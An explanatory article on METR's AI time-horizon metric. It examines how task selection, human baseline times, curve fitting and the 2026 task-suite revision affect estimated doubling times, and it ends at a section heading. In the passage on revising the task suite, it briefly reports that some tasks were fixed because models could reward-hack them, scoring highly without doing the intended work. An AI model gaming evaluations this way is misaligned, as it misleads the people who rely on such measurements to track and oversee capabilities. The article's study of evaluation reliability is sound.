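# Limits of AI time-horizon forecasts: how task selection and human baselines can shift trend estimates

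## What a time horizon is and how the trend is calculated

A time horizon expresses what an AI model can do in units of human working time. If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, it has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. In March 2025, Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, and METR has published new measurements since. Its chart plots each model's horizon against its release date. On a logarithmic vertical scale, the points for the leading models lie close to a straight line, which means the horizon has doubled at roughly regular intervals. The International AI Safety Report uses the chart as a key reference, according to the explainer *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, and forecasters extend the line to estimate when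 AI systems will manage projects of a month or longer.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update, published on November 20, 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news outlet The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon of the best models doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

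Forecasts depend heavily on the doubling time. If a horizon of 40 hours doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in a year, to some 400 hours. If it doubles every seven months, the pace METR measured in its first paper, it grows a little more than threefold, to about 130 hours. METR calculates both the horizon and its doubling time from the tasks it chooses and the length in human time it assigns to each, so both choices affect the forecast.

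### What the hours measure

A model's time horizon measures the length of the tasks it can complete by how long they take people, not by how long the model can work alone. Confusing the two is the most common misreading of METR's chart, and it is an easy mistake because horizons are given in units of time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing an MIT Technology Review article, notes that readers have often misinterpreted the chart. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, at 4 hours and 50 minutes, a figure cited in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). That figure refers to human working time. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that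 carries the chart. This is in large part because they take fewer actions and often write in one go the code that a person would build up by trial. If a task takes people two hours, a model that finishes it in twenty minutes gets the same credit as one that needs an hour and a half.

METR counts a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. A long task in METR's sense is closer to debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

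The 50% refers to a model's average success across tasks of similar length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it succeeded on every attempt for about a third of them, failed on every attempt for another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The model's chance of completing a particular two-hour task may therefore be much higher or lower than 50%, depending on the task.

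### Choosing tasks and timing people

The calculation starts from a fixed list of tasks, called the task suite. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, almost all from three sources, and task length differs greatly from one source to another.

The shortest tasks are the 66 Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), single steps of a programmer's work that take a person one to 30 seconds. In one, the model must pick the shell script from four files: "run.sh", "run.txt", "run.py" and "run.md". This takes a person three seconds. METR wrote these tasks to measure models from before 2023. Those models would have failed nearly all longer tasks, leaving the early part of the chart empty.

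HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplies 97 tasks that take people from one minute to 30 hours. In a typical task from the middle of that range, the model receives example files in two data formats and must work out the rules for converting one into the other, then write a Python script that applies them. This task takes a person 56 minutes.

The remaining seven come from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems. One task is to speed up a script for fine-tuning a language model as much as possible without changing the script's behavior. All seven have a human time of eight hours, because METR fixed the time and let the quality of the result vary.

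For the other two sources, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and timed them doing the tasks. The first paper uses more than 800 of these attempts, called baselines, which total 2,529 hours. The baseliners generally work from the same instructions as the AI agents. METR defines a task's human time as the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. This choice of average affects the results. 21 HCAST tasks had no baselines, so Kwa and colleagues used researchers' estimates for them.

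### Running the models

Next, each model attempts each task several times. METR connects the model to a scaffold, a program that gives it tools such as a command line and returns the results of its actions. Kwa and colleagues ran each model about eight times per task; METR now lists six as the standard number on its chart page. Repeated runs matter because the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on another, even when nothing about the task or setup has changed.

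Every run is scored as a success or a failure. Many tasks have a right answer, but others produce a score, such as the speed of a program, and for these METR sets a threshold that represents human performance. In HCAST, this threshold is the target score that the baseliners also try to reach. In RE-Bench, it is the average score that people reached in runs of seven to nine hours, so a model "completes an eight-hour task" when it does at least as well as the average expert did in about that time.

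Many tasks in the suite are closely related, and a model that can do one task in a family can often do the others. To keep large families from dominating the result, Kwa and colleagues weighted each task by one over the square root of its family's size. In a family of nine, each task gets a weight of one third, so the family counts as much as three unrelated tasks instead of nine.

### Fitting the success curve

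At this point there is, for each model, a long list of tasks with a human time and a record of successes and failures. Short tasks mostly go well and long ones mostly badly. METR summarizes the list with a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near 100% on the shortest tasks to near 0% on the longest:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the model's probability of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability and turns zero into one half. The fit estimates h and β separately for each model.

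When a task's human time t equals h, the difference of the logarithms is zero and the probability is one half, whatever the value of β. So h is the 50% time horizon. The meaning of β is easier to see in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. With natural logarithms, the formula above is the same as

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

If β is 1, doubling a task's length halves the odds of success. If β is 2, it cuts the odds to a quarter, and the curve drops steeply around the horizon. If β is small, the curve is shallow, so the model fails at a fair number of short tasks and still succeeds at some very long ones.

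The horizon at any other success rate follows from the same two numbers. An 80% chance of success means odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1. Setting (h/t)^β equal to 4 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

t = h(1/4)^(1/β)

When β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to β values from about 0.8 to 1. The formula can also give a 99% horizon, which is 73 seconds for a model with a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 1. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a few broken tasks could change the result substantially.

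The formula uses the logarithm of human time because the original tasks range from one second to 30 hours, a factor of more than 100,000, and an ordinary scale would crowd together all the tasks under an hour. This also assumes that the step from three minutes to 30 is as hard for a model as the step from 30 minutes to five hours, because both multiply the human time by ten. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replace the straight line inside the formula with a flexible curve and find that the step from three minutes to 30 is much easier. Kwa and colleagues call their fit "fairly good" and point to a visible jump in success rates between the SWAA tasks and the longer HCAST ones.

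The method borrows from item response theory, the statistics behind many standardized tests. Test designers usually estimate a question's difficulty from how many test-takers get it wrong. METR instead bases a task's difficulty only on how long it takes humans, so a ten-minute task is rated equally hard however many AI models fail it. This lets METR state the result in hours, but it also means that errors in the human times carry directly into the horizons.

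### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a suite contains only tasks that take a person either 30 minutes or eight hours. Model A comes out in January 2025 and model B in January 2026.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 30-minute tasks | 80% | 94% |
| Success on 8-hour tasks | 20% | 50% |
| β | 1 | 1 |
| 50% horizon | 2 hours | 8 hours |
| 80% horizon | 30 minutes | 2 hours |

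Model A's odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones. The long tasks take 16 times as long, and the odds on them are one-sixteenth as high, so β is 1. On the short tasks, the odds of 4 equal h divided by half an hour, so the horizon h is two hours. No task in the suite takes two hours, so the horizon is read from the curve between the two groups of tasks.

Model B succeeds on 94% of the short tasks, odds of about 16 to 1, and on half of the long ones, odds of 1 to 1. Its odds also fall by a factor of 16, so β is again 1. Its horizon is eight hours, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon grew from two hours to eight between the two releases, which is two doublings in twelve months, or a doubling time of six months.

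Real results never fall exactly on the curve. With a hundred or more tasks of different lengths, logistic regression finds the values of h and β that make the recorded successes and failures most probable, taking the family weights into account. The fit also includes a mild penalty on extreme values, known as regularization. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the regularization that had affected its published measurements.

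### From horizons to a doubling time

METR fits a straight line by ordinary least squares, with the logarithm of each model's horizon as the outcome and the date its developer first announced it as the predictor. If the slope of that line is b per day, the horizon doubles every (ln 2)/b days. In the revised version of their paper, Kwa and colleagues give a doubling time of 207 days for the period since 2019. Using the 80% horizon changes the level of the line but barely changes its slope, giving a doubling time of 204 days.

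The 207-day doubling time has a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. This means the horizon grows by a factor of about 3.4 per year, with an interval of 2.9 to 4.6. The interval comes from a bootstrap, which estimates how much the result would vary with different samples of the same kind of data. Each of the 10,000 repetitions redrew the task families at random, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all, then redrew the tasks within those families and the runs within those tasks. It then refitted everything from the success curves to the trend line. Families are redrawn first because results on tasks in the same family tend to be similar, and treating those tasks as independent evidence would make the interval too narrow.

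The interval around a single model's horizon can be very wide. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The trend is less uncertain because the errors in different models' horizons are correlated. A sample with many easy tasks raises every model's horizon but barely changes the slope. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope than in any particular model's horizon.

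The interval reflects random variation in the choice of tasks and runs, but not uncertainty in the human times, which stay the same in all 10,000 rounds. If one baseliner needs 40 minutes for a task and another needs three hours, the calculation treats their geometric mean, 85 minutes, as exact. Kwa and colleagues multiplied the human times by random factors in a separate check on their forecast, but the published interval does not include that variation. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the horizons and found that the horizons' intervals widen by 14%. The bootstrap also redraws only from tasks already in the suite, so if the suite favors work that suits AI models, the redrawn versions will too.

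### The result of March 2025

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) presented the time horizon as a way to understand why models that were improving very quickly by some standards still could not reliably do fairly low-skill computer work, such as that of a remote executive assistant. On the first suite of 170 tasks, the best model of the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. The best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

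The revised paper adds OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, with a horizon of 110 minutes. The chart begins with GPT-2, from 2019, which has a horizon of two seconds. The horizon grew by a factor of 3,300, or nearly twelve doublings, in a little over six years.

The original paper's headline figure was a doubling every seven months for the whole period from 2019, but recent news coverage often gives a different number. Newsroom America and Faisal both write that the original chart showed a doubling every four months. The paper also contains a faster estimate of 143 days, or a little under five months, based on models from 2024 alone. Kwa and colleagues noted that o3 lay above the long-run line and that the trend might have sped up. They had little confidence in a separate trend for 2024 and 2025, which rested on seven frontier models.

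## Errors that shift the curve and errors that change its slope

METR says on its chart page that the human times behind the chart probably overestimate how long an expert would need, because the people it timed knew less about the surrounding project than someone doing similar work in a day job. If every human time is too long by the same factor, the result is a level error, in which every horizon is too long by that factor but the doubling time is still right. If the mistake is larger for long tasks than for short ones, or larger for new models than for old ones, the result is a slope error, and the doubling time is wrong too.

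### The same factor for every task

Suppose METR records k times the true human time for every task. The success curve depends only on the ratio h/t, so when every t becomes kt, the fit returns kh instead of h, and the predicted probabilities stay the same. On a logarithmic scale,

log(kh) = log k + log h

Every point on the chart moves up by the same distance, log k, so a line through the points keeps its slope and the doubling time does not change.

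The forecast dates do change. A horizon that is k times too long is log₂(k) doublings ahead of the truth. If D is the doubling time, the true horizon therefore reaches any target later than the forecast by

delay = D × log₂(k)

Correcting a tenfold overestimate of human times delays every crossing date by 3.3 doublings, which is 23 months at a doubling time of seven months and 12 months at the recent pace of 3.6 months. A level error therefore shifts the dates less when the trend is faster. The dates move only because forecasters state their targets in real working time, such as a month of an engineer's work. An error in a task's human time doesn't affect when a model first completes that task.

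### A factor that grows with task length

A simple way to describe a slope error is a power law. If t is the true human time, the recorded time is

t′ = c·t^γ

When γ is 1, this is a level error of size c. When γ is greater than 1, long tasks are stretched relative to short ones. The horizons follow the same rule, h′ = c·h^γ, and taking logarithms gives

log h′ = log c + γ log h

Each true doubling of the horizon now appears on the chart as γ doublings, so the recorded doubling time is D/γ.

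If an error doubles the recorded length of eight-hour tasks relative to one-minute tasks, the recorded ratio between them is 960 instead of 480. γ is then log 960/log 480, or about 1.11, and a true doubling time of seven months appears as 6.3 months. The effect is small because there are almost nine doublings between one minute and eight hours, and the error adds only one more.

The same twofold error distorts the trend more when it builds up over a narrower range of task lengths. Suppose the human times are accurate up to one hour and then increasingly too long, until a true eight-hour task has a recorded time of 16 hours. The true horizon doubles three times between one hour and eight, which takes 21 months at seven months per doubling. The recorded horizon doubles four times in that period, or once every 5.25 months. The recorded doubling time is therefore a quarter too short, and the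 trend line bends upward at one hour even though the real pace is constant. If the overestimate stays at a factor of two beyond eight hours, the recorded doubling time returns to seven months.

The table shows the doubling time that would be recorded if the true one were seven months and the overestimate grew evenly across the range on a logarithmic scale.

| Range of true task lengths | Doublings in the range | Twofold error | Fourfold error |
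|---|---|---|---|
| A factor of 10,000 | 13.3 | 6.5 months | 6.1 months |
| 1 minute to 8 hours | 8.9 | 6.3 months | 5.7 months |
| 1 hour to 8 hours | 3 | 5.25 months | 4.2 months |

Errors that depend on the model instead of the task work the same way. If an error doubles the measured horizons of the newest models relative to those of models from a year earlier, a year with 1.7 true doublings appears to have 2.7, and the estimated doubling time falls from seven months to 4.4. If the same error builds up over six years, the estimate falls only to 6.4 months.

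### The case that a tenfold error would not matter

In the caption to their main chart, Kwa and colleagues write that even if their absolute measurements are off by a factor of ten, the trend still predicts that within a decade AI agents will be able to do a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. This argument assumes that the error shifts the curve without changing its slope. It also assumes that the trend is steep enough for the few doublings in a factor of ten to happen quickly, that the pace holds through those doublings, and that progress on METR's tasks carries over to ordinary software work.

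If all of this is granted, even a large error in the measured horizon would leave a one-month horizon less than a decade away. An appendix to the paper starts from OpenAI's o1, with a horizon of 39 minutes, and a doubling time of 218 days. A horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, is then about eight doublings, or 4.8 years, away. If o1's true horizon were half as long, this would add one doubling, or 0.6 years. If the true doubling time were twice as long, it would add 4.8 years. If o1's true horizon were a tenth as long, the wait would be 11.3 doublings, or 6.8 years. It would pass ten years only if the true doubling time were also about one and a half times the measured one.

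The weak point is the assumption that the error is the same at every task length. Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, argued in a January 2026 note for METR that the task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, so even an error that grows with task length would not affect the doubling time much. The first row of the table supports this for the long-run trend. A twofold error across that range takes half a month off a seven-month doubling time, and a fourfold error takes off less than one month. Kwa also notes that random noise in the baselines had minimal impact in the paper's sensitivity analysis. That check is less relevant here because the noise was independent of task length and so could not produce a systematic tilt.

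### Which way the errors tilt

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, rejects the defence outright. Besides objecting to how METR recruited and paid its baseliners, he argues that the human times are not all "compromised in the same way". He thinks too few of the baseliners were working in their own specialty. Even a specialist needs some minimum time for a very short task, but might finish a "long" task in a fraction of the recorded time. Better baseliners would therefore reduce the times for long tasks proportionally more than for short ones, which would lengthen the doubling time. In the terms used above, Witkin thinks γ is greater than 1.

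The little direct evidence on this point suggests the opposite, that the advantage of knowing the code shrinks as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues timed contractors and the regular maintainers of a METR code repository on the same issues. On three issues that took a maintainer five minutes, the contractors needed 14 to 19 times as long. On one that took a maintainer 20 minutes, the contractor needed about 5.5 times as long, and the solution was poor. But these are four issues, all short for a maintainer, and Witkin's claim is about tasks of many hours.

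Witkin also argues that contamination is a problem, since a model may have seen a task or its solution in training. He estimates that almost two thirds of the HCAST tasks in the first suite are at some risk. Contamination that helped all models equally would be close to a level error. It would change the slope if newer models had memorized more, or if the public tasks were concentrated at certain lengths. In a review of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) recalculated the horizons using only the private tasks. Most moved by 5 to 10%, some up and some down, but the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model at the time, fell by 40%. A change that mainly affects the newest model changes the slope, whatever its cause. METR traced the drop to the model's high RE-Bench scores, which seem legitimate, and Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks.

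Three other errors may make the trend look flatter than it is. METR averages only successful attempts, which makes recorded times too short, especially for the longest tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeed. Kwa and colleagues therefore say they may be underestimating the pace of improvement. On tasks of five to 15 minutes, baseliners spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This overhead lengthens short tasks relative to long ones, which also hides some of the progress. ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger baseliners may have taken the harder tasks, which would make the recorded times for those tasks too short for a typical professional and again understate progress. Outsiders cannot test this without more data from METR.

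Random error has the opposite effect. If human times are measured with noise, the longest recorded times will include more overestimates than underestimates, because overestimation makes a task more likely to rank among the longest. METR concludes that the times for most of its longest tasks are probably overestimates and that this inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest models. When it capped all human times at eight hours, the horizons of recent models fell by 10 to 15%, and those of older models fell by less.

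Witkin is right that the errors are uneven, but that doesn't show that the measured doubling time is too short. For the trend since 2019, the errors would have to be very uneven on net to change the doubling time much. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic error as large as the spread between individual baseliners changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3. At seven months per doubling, that shifts the date when the trend reaches any given horizon by a little over eight months.

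### A slope error that METR found

A large slope error did appear when Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of problems from large open-source software projects. Annotators guessed how long each problem would take an engineer with a few hours' experience of the code, and sorted the problems into four time categories. Kwa and colleagues assigned 3.9 minutes to the "under 15 minutes" category and two hours to the "one to four hours" category, then had baseliners work on six problems. The four from the shortest category took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, a geometric mean of 33 minutes. The two longer ones took between two and three hours each.

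The annotators' estimates were thus about right for the long problems and roughly eight times too short for the easy ones. The two groups differ in length by a factor of 31 in the annotators' estimates but by a factor of four in the baseliners' times, which gives a γ of about 2.5. As the formula predicts, the benchmark showed a much faster trend, with a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Multiplying 70 days by 2.5 gives about 170 days, which more than accounts for the difference. Six problems allow only a rough correction, but they show that using guessed times can halve the measured doubling time.

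### The apparent acceleration of 2025

Kwa's reply applies to the long-run trend, but it is much weaker for any trend measured over a year or two, because the best models' horizons then cross only a small part of the 10,000-fold range. His note cites a colleague, Tom Cunningham, who points out that most of the longer tasks have no baselines. If METR systematically over- or underestimates their length, it could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. Cotra, who works at METR, likewise says that human times for long tasks are more often guessed than measured. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of all human times in the 228-task TH1.1 suite come from an expert's judgment.

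The acceleration is modest. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025 up to August, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. If the overstatement of horizons doubled as they rose from one hour to eight, a true doubling time of 185 days would be measured as 139, which is nearly the whole difference between 2024 and 2025.

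At the time, an even smaller error could have made steady growth look like acceleration. Between February and August 2025, the best measured horizon rose from about 50 minutes to 2 hours and 17 minutes. If METR had overestimated the length of tasks at the upper end of that range by 30% relative to those at the lower end, a steady doubling time of 185 days would have looked like 135 days. If METR had instead underestimated the longer tasks by the same factor, the true doubling time would have been about 107 days, and the chart would have shown only part of the acceleration.

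The 3.6-month doubling time of late 2026 is harder to explain by errors in the human times. Suppose recorded horizons grow from two hours to 40 hours at that rate. For the true doubling time to be seven months throughout, the human times for the 40-hour tasks would have to be overestimated by a factor of more than four relative to those for the two-hour tasks. That is a large error, though smaller than the one in SWE-bench Verified.

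### How to detect each error

Researchers cannot detect a level error from the chart alone. If every human time were multiplied by ten, the trend line would be just as straight and the success curves would fit just as well. To detect a level error, they need an outside standard, such as the times specialists take on a sample of METR's tasks. If the error is uniform, the sampled tasks can all be the same length, and any length will work.

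To find a slope error, researchers need to time people on tasks of several lengths, especially the long tasks that now have only estimates, and check whether the ratio of new to recorded times changes with length. They can also calculate each model's horizon with two sets of tasks or human times. A constant ratio between the two horizons suggests a level error, and a ratio that drifts as models improve suggests a slope error. The ratio clearly drifts in the SWE-bench comparison. Claude 3 Opus, one of the weaker models, had a horizon 7.8 times as long on METR's tasks as on SWE-bench, while o1's was slightly shorter on METR's tasks.

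Agreement between benchmarks is weaker evidence than it looks. In a comment under his essay in Transformer, a publication about AI, Witkin points out that many other benchmarks also rely on annotators' guesses for their human times, so they may share the same bias. A straight line on the chart is also weak evidence, since an error that follows the power law across the whole range would not bend it.

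An error that affects only part of the range of task lengths can be detected, because its effect depends on task length rather than date. If inflated times for tasks of one to eight hours caused the 2025 bend, models from lagging developers should show a similar bend when their own horizons pass one hour, even if that happens a year later. A real acceleration across the industry would instead appear at about the same date for all developers, whatever horizons they had reached.

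## How changing the list of tasks changed the trend

Measuring the same models on two sets of tasks is one way to detect a slope error. METR did nearly this in January 2026, when *Time Horizon 1.1* compared results from a revised task suite, TH1.1, with results from the March 2025 suite, which METR now calls TH1. Most of the models and tasks were the same, but the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days with TH1 to 131 days with TH1.1.

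### From 170 tasks to 228

METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The new tasks all come from HCAST, which already supplied more than half of TH1. METR had left these tasks out of the first paper, and they later passed its quality checks. Of the revised tasks, 27 received a new definition, 13 a new human time, and 13 both. METR generally changed or dropped a task because its description was confusing, its scoring contained errors, or models could easily "reward-hack" it (get a high score without doing the intended work).

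The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. HCAST now makes up 69% of the suite, up from 57%. The suite still has 66 of the very short SWAA tasks, and the number of RE-Bench tasks fell from seven to five.

These changes can raise or lower horizons. Repairing a task that nobody could pass mainly helps strong models, because weak ones would probably fail the repaired version too. Closing a loophole lowers the horizons of models that exploited it. Adding tasks that are unusually hard for their length also lowers a model's horizon, especially if the model had a fair chance of passing tasks of that length.

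### How the trend moved

| Period | Doubling time on TH1 | Doubling time on TH1.1 | Change in growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | almost none |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 26% faster |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 23% faster |

METR describes progress since 2023 as 20% more rapid on TH1.1 than on TH1, but that figure is the reduction in the doubling time, which is 21% before rounding. The growth rate is the inverse of the doubling time, so it rose by 165.3/130.8 − 1, or 26%. The horizon grows 4.6-fold per year on TH1 and 6.9-fold on TH1.1, which compounds to 21-fold and 48-fold over two years.

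Comparing two models shows why the trend is faster on TH1.1 than on TH1. The horizon of GPT-4 1106, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 from November 2023, fell from 8.5 minutes on TH1 to 3.6 minutes on TH1.1, while that of Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, rose from 289 minutes to 320. The gap between the two models grew from log₂(289/8.5), or 5.1 doublings, to log₂(320/3.6), or 6.5 doublings. They were released a little over two years apart, so the doubling time between them drops from 4.8 months to 3.8.

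About nine-tenths of that difference comes from the older model, GPT-4 1106, whose time horizon fell 57%, while that of Opus 4.5 rose only 11%. The faster trend therefore comes more from lower estimates for 2023 models than from higher estimates for 2025 ones, although some recent models rose substantially. GPT-5's time horizon, for example, rose 55%, from 138 minutes to 214.

METR re-measured only 14 of the 33 models that had TH1 horizons, so the two trend lines use overlapping but different sets of models. This hardly affects the result. A line through just seven models that METR lists with both horizons, from the GPT-4 of March 2023 to Opus 4.5, gives a doubling time of about 174 days with the TH1 figures and 138 with the TH1.1 figures. The growth rate is again 26% higher with TH1.1, and the two GPT-4 versions account for roughly three quarters of the change.

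The agreement on a doubling time of 196 days since 2019 is weak evidence that the trend is unaffected by the choice of tasks, because the revision barely changed the points at either end. METR didn't run GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new suite, partly because doing so would have required significant changes to the models' scaffold, so it reused their TH1 horizons. At the recent end, Opus 4.5's gain adds 0.15 of a doubling to a total of about 13. The GPT-4 models' horizons changed the most, but these models sit near the middle of the period, where a point has little influence on the slope of a fitted line. Their lower horizons pull the middle of the trend down, and METR notes that the long-run fit became slightly less linear. A forecaster who compares recent growth with the long-run trend now sees a sharper acceleration than before, and much of that difference comes from revising the tasks.

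Both sets of figures also predate March 2026, when METR corrected an error in its curve fitting. The error tended to shorten weak models' horizons and lengthen strong models' horizons, which made the trend too steep. According to METR, the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. Cutting Opus 4.5's horizon by 20% would reduce the 6.5 doublings to about 6.2 and lengthen the doubling time by about 5%, far less than the change between suites.

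### New tasks or new software

METR changed its evaluation software at the same time, moving from Vivaria, which it built in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. The two programs prompt models and connect them to tools in slightly different ways, which could affect scores even if the tasks stayed the same. To separate the two effects, we can use METR's runs of three models on all four combinations of old and new software and tasks. The table gives their 50% horizons in minutes.

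| | TH1 tasks, Vivaria | TH1 tasks, Inspect | TH1.1 tasks, Vivaria | TH1.1 tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

With the old tasks and the old software, the horizon doubles 3.4 times between GPT-4o and o3. Changing only the software raises this to 3.7 doublings, changing only the tasks raises it to 4.3, and changing both raises it to 4.6. The change in tasks therefore adds about three times as many doublings as the change in software. These numbers are rough because METR rounds the new horizons to whole minutes, which matters when a horizon is only five minutes.

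METR likewise attributes relatively little of the change to the switch from Vivaria to Inspect. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under Vivaria, perhaps because its prompts suited them. The other models' scores did not shift consistently in either direction. On the old tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes under Vivaria to 164 under Inspect, while Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270. METR tested the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the new tasks with Vivaria, before OpenAI retired the model. Its horizon still fell by 35%, so Inspect cannot have caused that drop.

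### Overlapping suites and their intervals

TH1.1's doubling time of 131 days is just inside TH1's 95% interval of 129 to 211 days, while TH1's 165 days is slightly outside TH1.1's interval of 107 to 161 days. As METR points out, these intervals are a poor test of whether the suites differ, even if they make the two results look statistically compatible. They describe how far the result might move if METR drew an entirely new set of tasks, but it kept 155 of the 170 original tasks, 102 of them without revision.

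Two suites that share most of their tasks also share most of their luck. If TH1 happens to contain an unusually easy set of one-hour tasks, TH1.1 contains many of the same ones. The results should therefore lie closer together than the results from two independent samples, and even a modest gap is informative. If s₁ and s₂ are the standard errors of the two doubling times and ρ is their correlation, the standard error of the difference is

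s = √(s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂)

The published intervals imply standard errors of about 21 days for the TH1 estimate and 14 days for the TH1.1 estimate. If the two task suites were independent, the standard error of the difference between the estimates would be about 25 days. The observed difference of 34.5 days would then be about 1.4 standard errors, which is unremarkable. But any substantial overlap between the suites would correlate the errors in the two estimates and make the same difference more significant. With an illustrative correlation of 0.7, the standard error would fall to about 15 days, and the difference would be 2.3 standard errors.

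METR says the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend. It calls this a natural consequence of updating the pool "without having a rigid selection criteria". METR has published principles for choosing tasks, and Kwa and colleagues described their datasets as designed to capture skills needed for research or software engineering. Two teams could follow that description and still assemble very different suites. METR added the 73 new tasks because they had passed quality checks by the time of the update. It did not sample them at random from a larger body of work.

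METR's bootstrap treats the tasks in the suite as a sample of a larger population, but nobody has defined that population. This makes any interval around the trend harder to interpret than an opinion poll's margin of error, which refers to a defined population such as registered voters. The March 2026 review of modelling assumptions ranks the task distribution as the most important source of uncertainty in the horizons, ahead of every analysis choice it tested. METR estimates that the task distribution often shifts the horizons of recent models by a factor of two in either direction. The TH1.1 suite has about 80 task families, which differ in topic and messiness as well as length, so the result at a given length depends strongly on which kinds of task happen to be common at that length.

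### Fourteen tasks between one hour and four

The small number of tasks matters most near the best models' horizons. *How to game the METR plot*, an essay on the forum LessWrong written after the release of Claude Opus 4.5, points out that horizons moved through the one-to-four-hour range during 2025, where TH1 has only 14 tasks. The essay objects to drawing conclusions about AGI timelines, investment and the US-China race from so few tasks.

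The mathematics of the fit gives an idea of how much one task can matter. If β is held constant, the logistic fit chooses the horizon at which the predicted number of successes, after weighting, equals the actual number. The total score then determines the horizon, regardless of which tasks the model solved. Now suppose that tasks are spread evenly on the logarithmic scale, with n of them for each doubling of length. Solving one more task raises the horizon by 1/n of a doubling, so

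h_new = h_old × 2^(1/n)

The range from one to four hours spans two doublings and contains 14 tasks, or seven per doubling. At that density, solving one more task raises a model's time horizon by about 10%, and solving two more raises it by 22%. If the horizon doubles every seven months, one task equals a month of progress. This range had only moderately fewer tasks per doubling than the rest of the suite, since the 97 HCAST tasks in TH1 cover almost 11 doublings, or about nine tasks per doubling.

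Scores from late 2025 are consistent with this. A commenter under the essay noted that Opus 4.5 scored 75% on the combined suite and o3 scored 66%, a difference of about 15 of the 170 tasks, while Opus 4.5's horizon was about three times as long. The essay also recovers the straight-line trend from each model's overall accuracy and a constant β of 0.7, without using data on which tasks the models passed. This suggests, according to the essay, that the trend follows almost automatically from the logistic formula.

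A METR researcher replied, in a personal capacity, that many other curves produce the same exponential trend. The researcher attributed the trend to task lengths being spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale while the models' raw scores on them rise roughly in a straight line. This answers the complaint about the formula, but the choice of tasks matters as much as before. If human time determines difficulty, adding more tasks of one length only makes the horizon estimate more precise. Otherwise, the number and kind of tasks at each length become part of what the horizon measures.

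Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, succeeded on about 60% of tasks of one to two hours, yet its horizon was just under an hour. It failed all six tasks of two to four hours, which pulled the whole curve down. According to the essay, most of those six were "capture the flag" contests, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The essay suggests that Anthropic may have been cautious about training its models in cybersecurity, though there is no direct evidence for this. Whatever the reason, when one type of work dominates a range of task lengths, the fit cannot distinguish weakness at that work from weakness at long tasks.

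The count of 14 still understates the evidence, since the logistic curve also uses tasks outside the range. Another commenter estimated horizons with a local method that relies mainly on tasks of similar length, and found a similar overall trend with somewhat wider intervals. The criticism therefore applies more to comparisons of individual models, or to a trend measured over a few months, than to the growth since 2019. One of the original paper's authors, replying to the essay, disagreed with some of its claims but ranked the limited number and distribution of tasks among the top reasons people overrate or misread time horizons.

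### Which tasks end up in a suite

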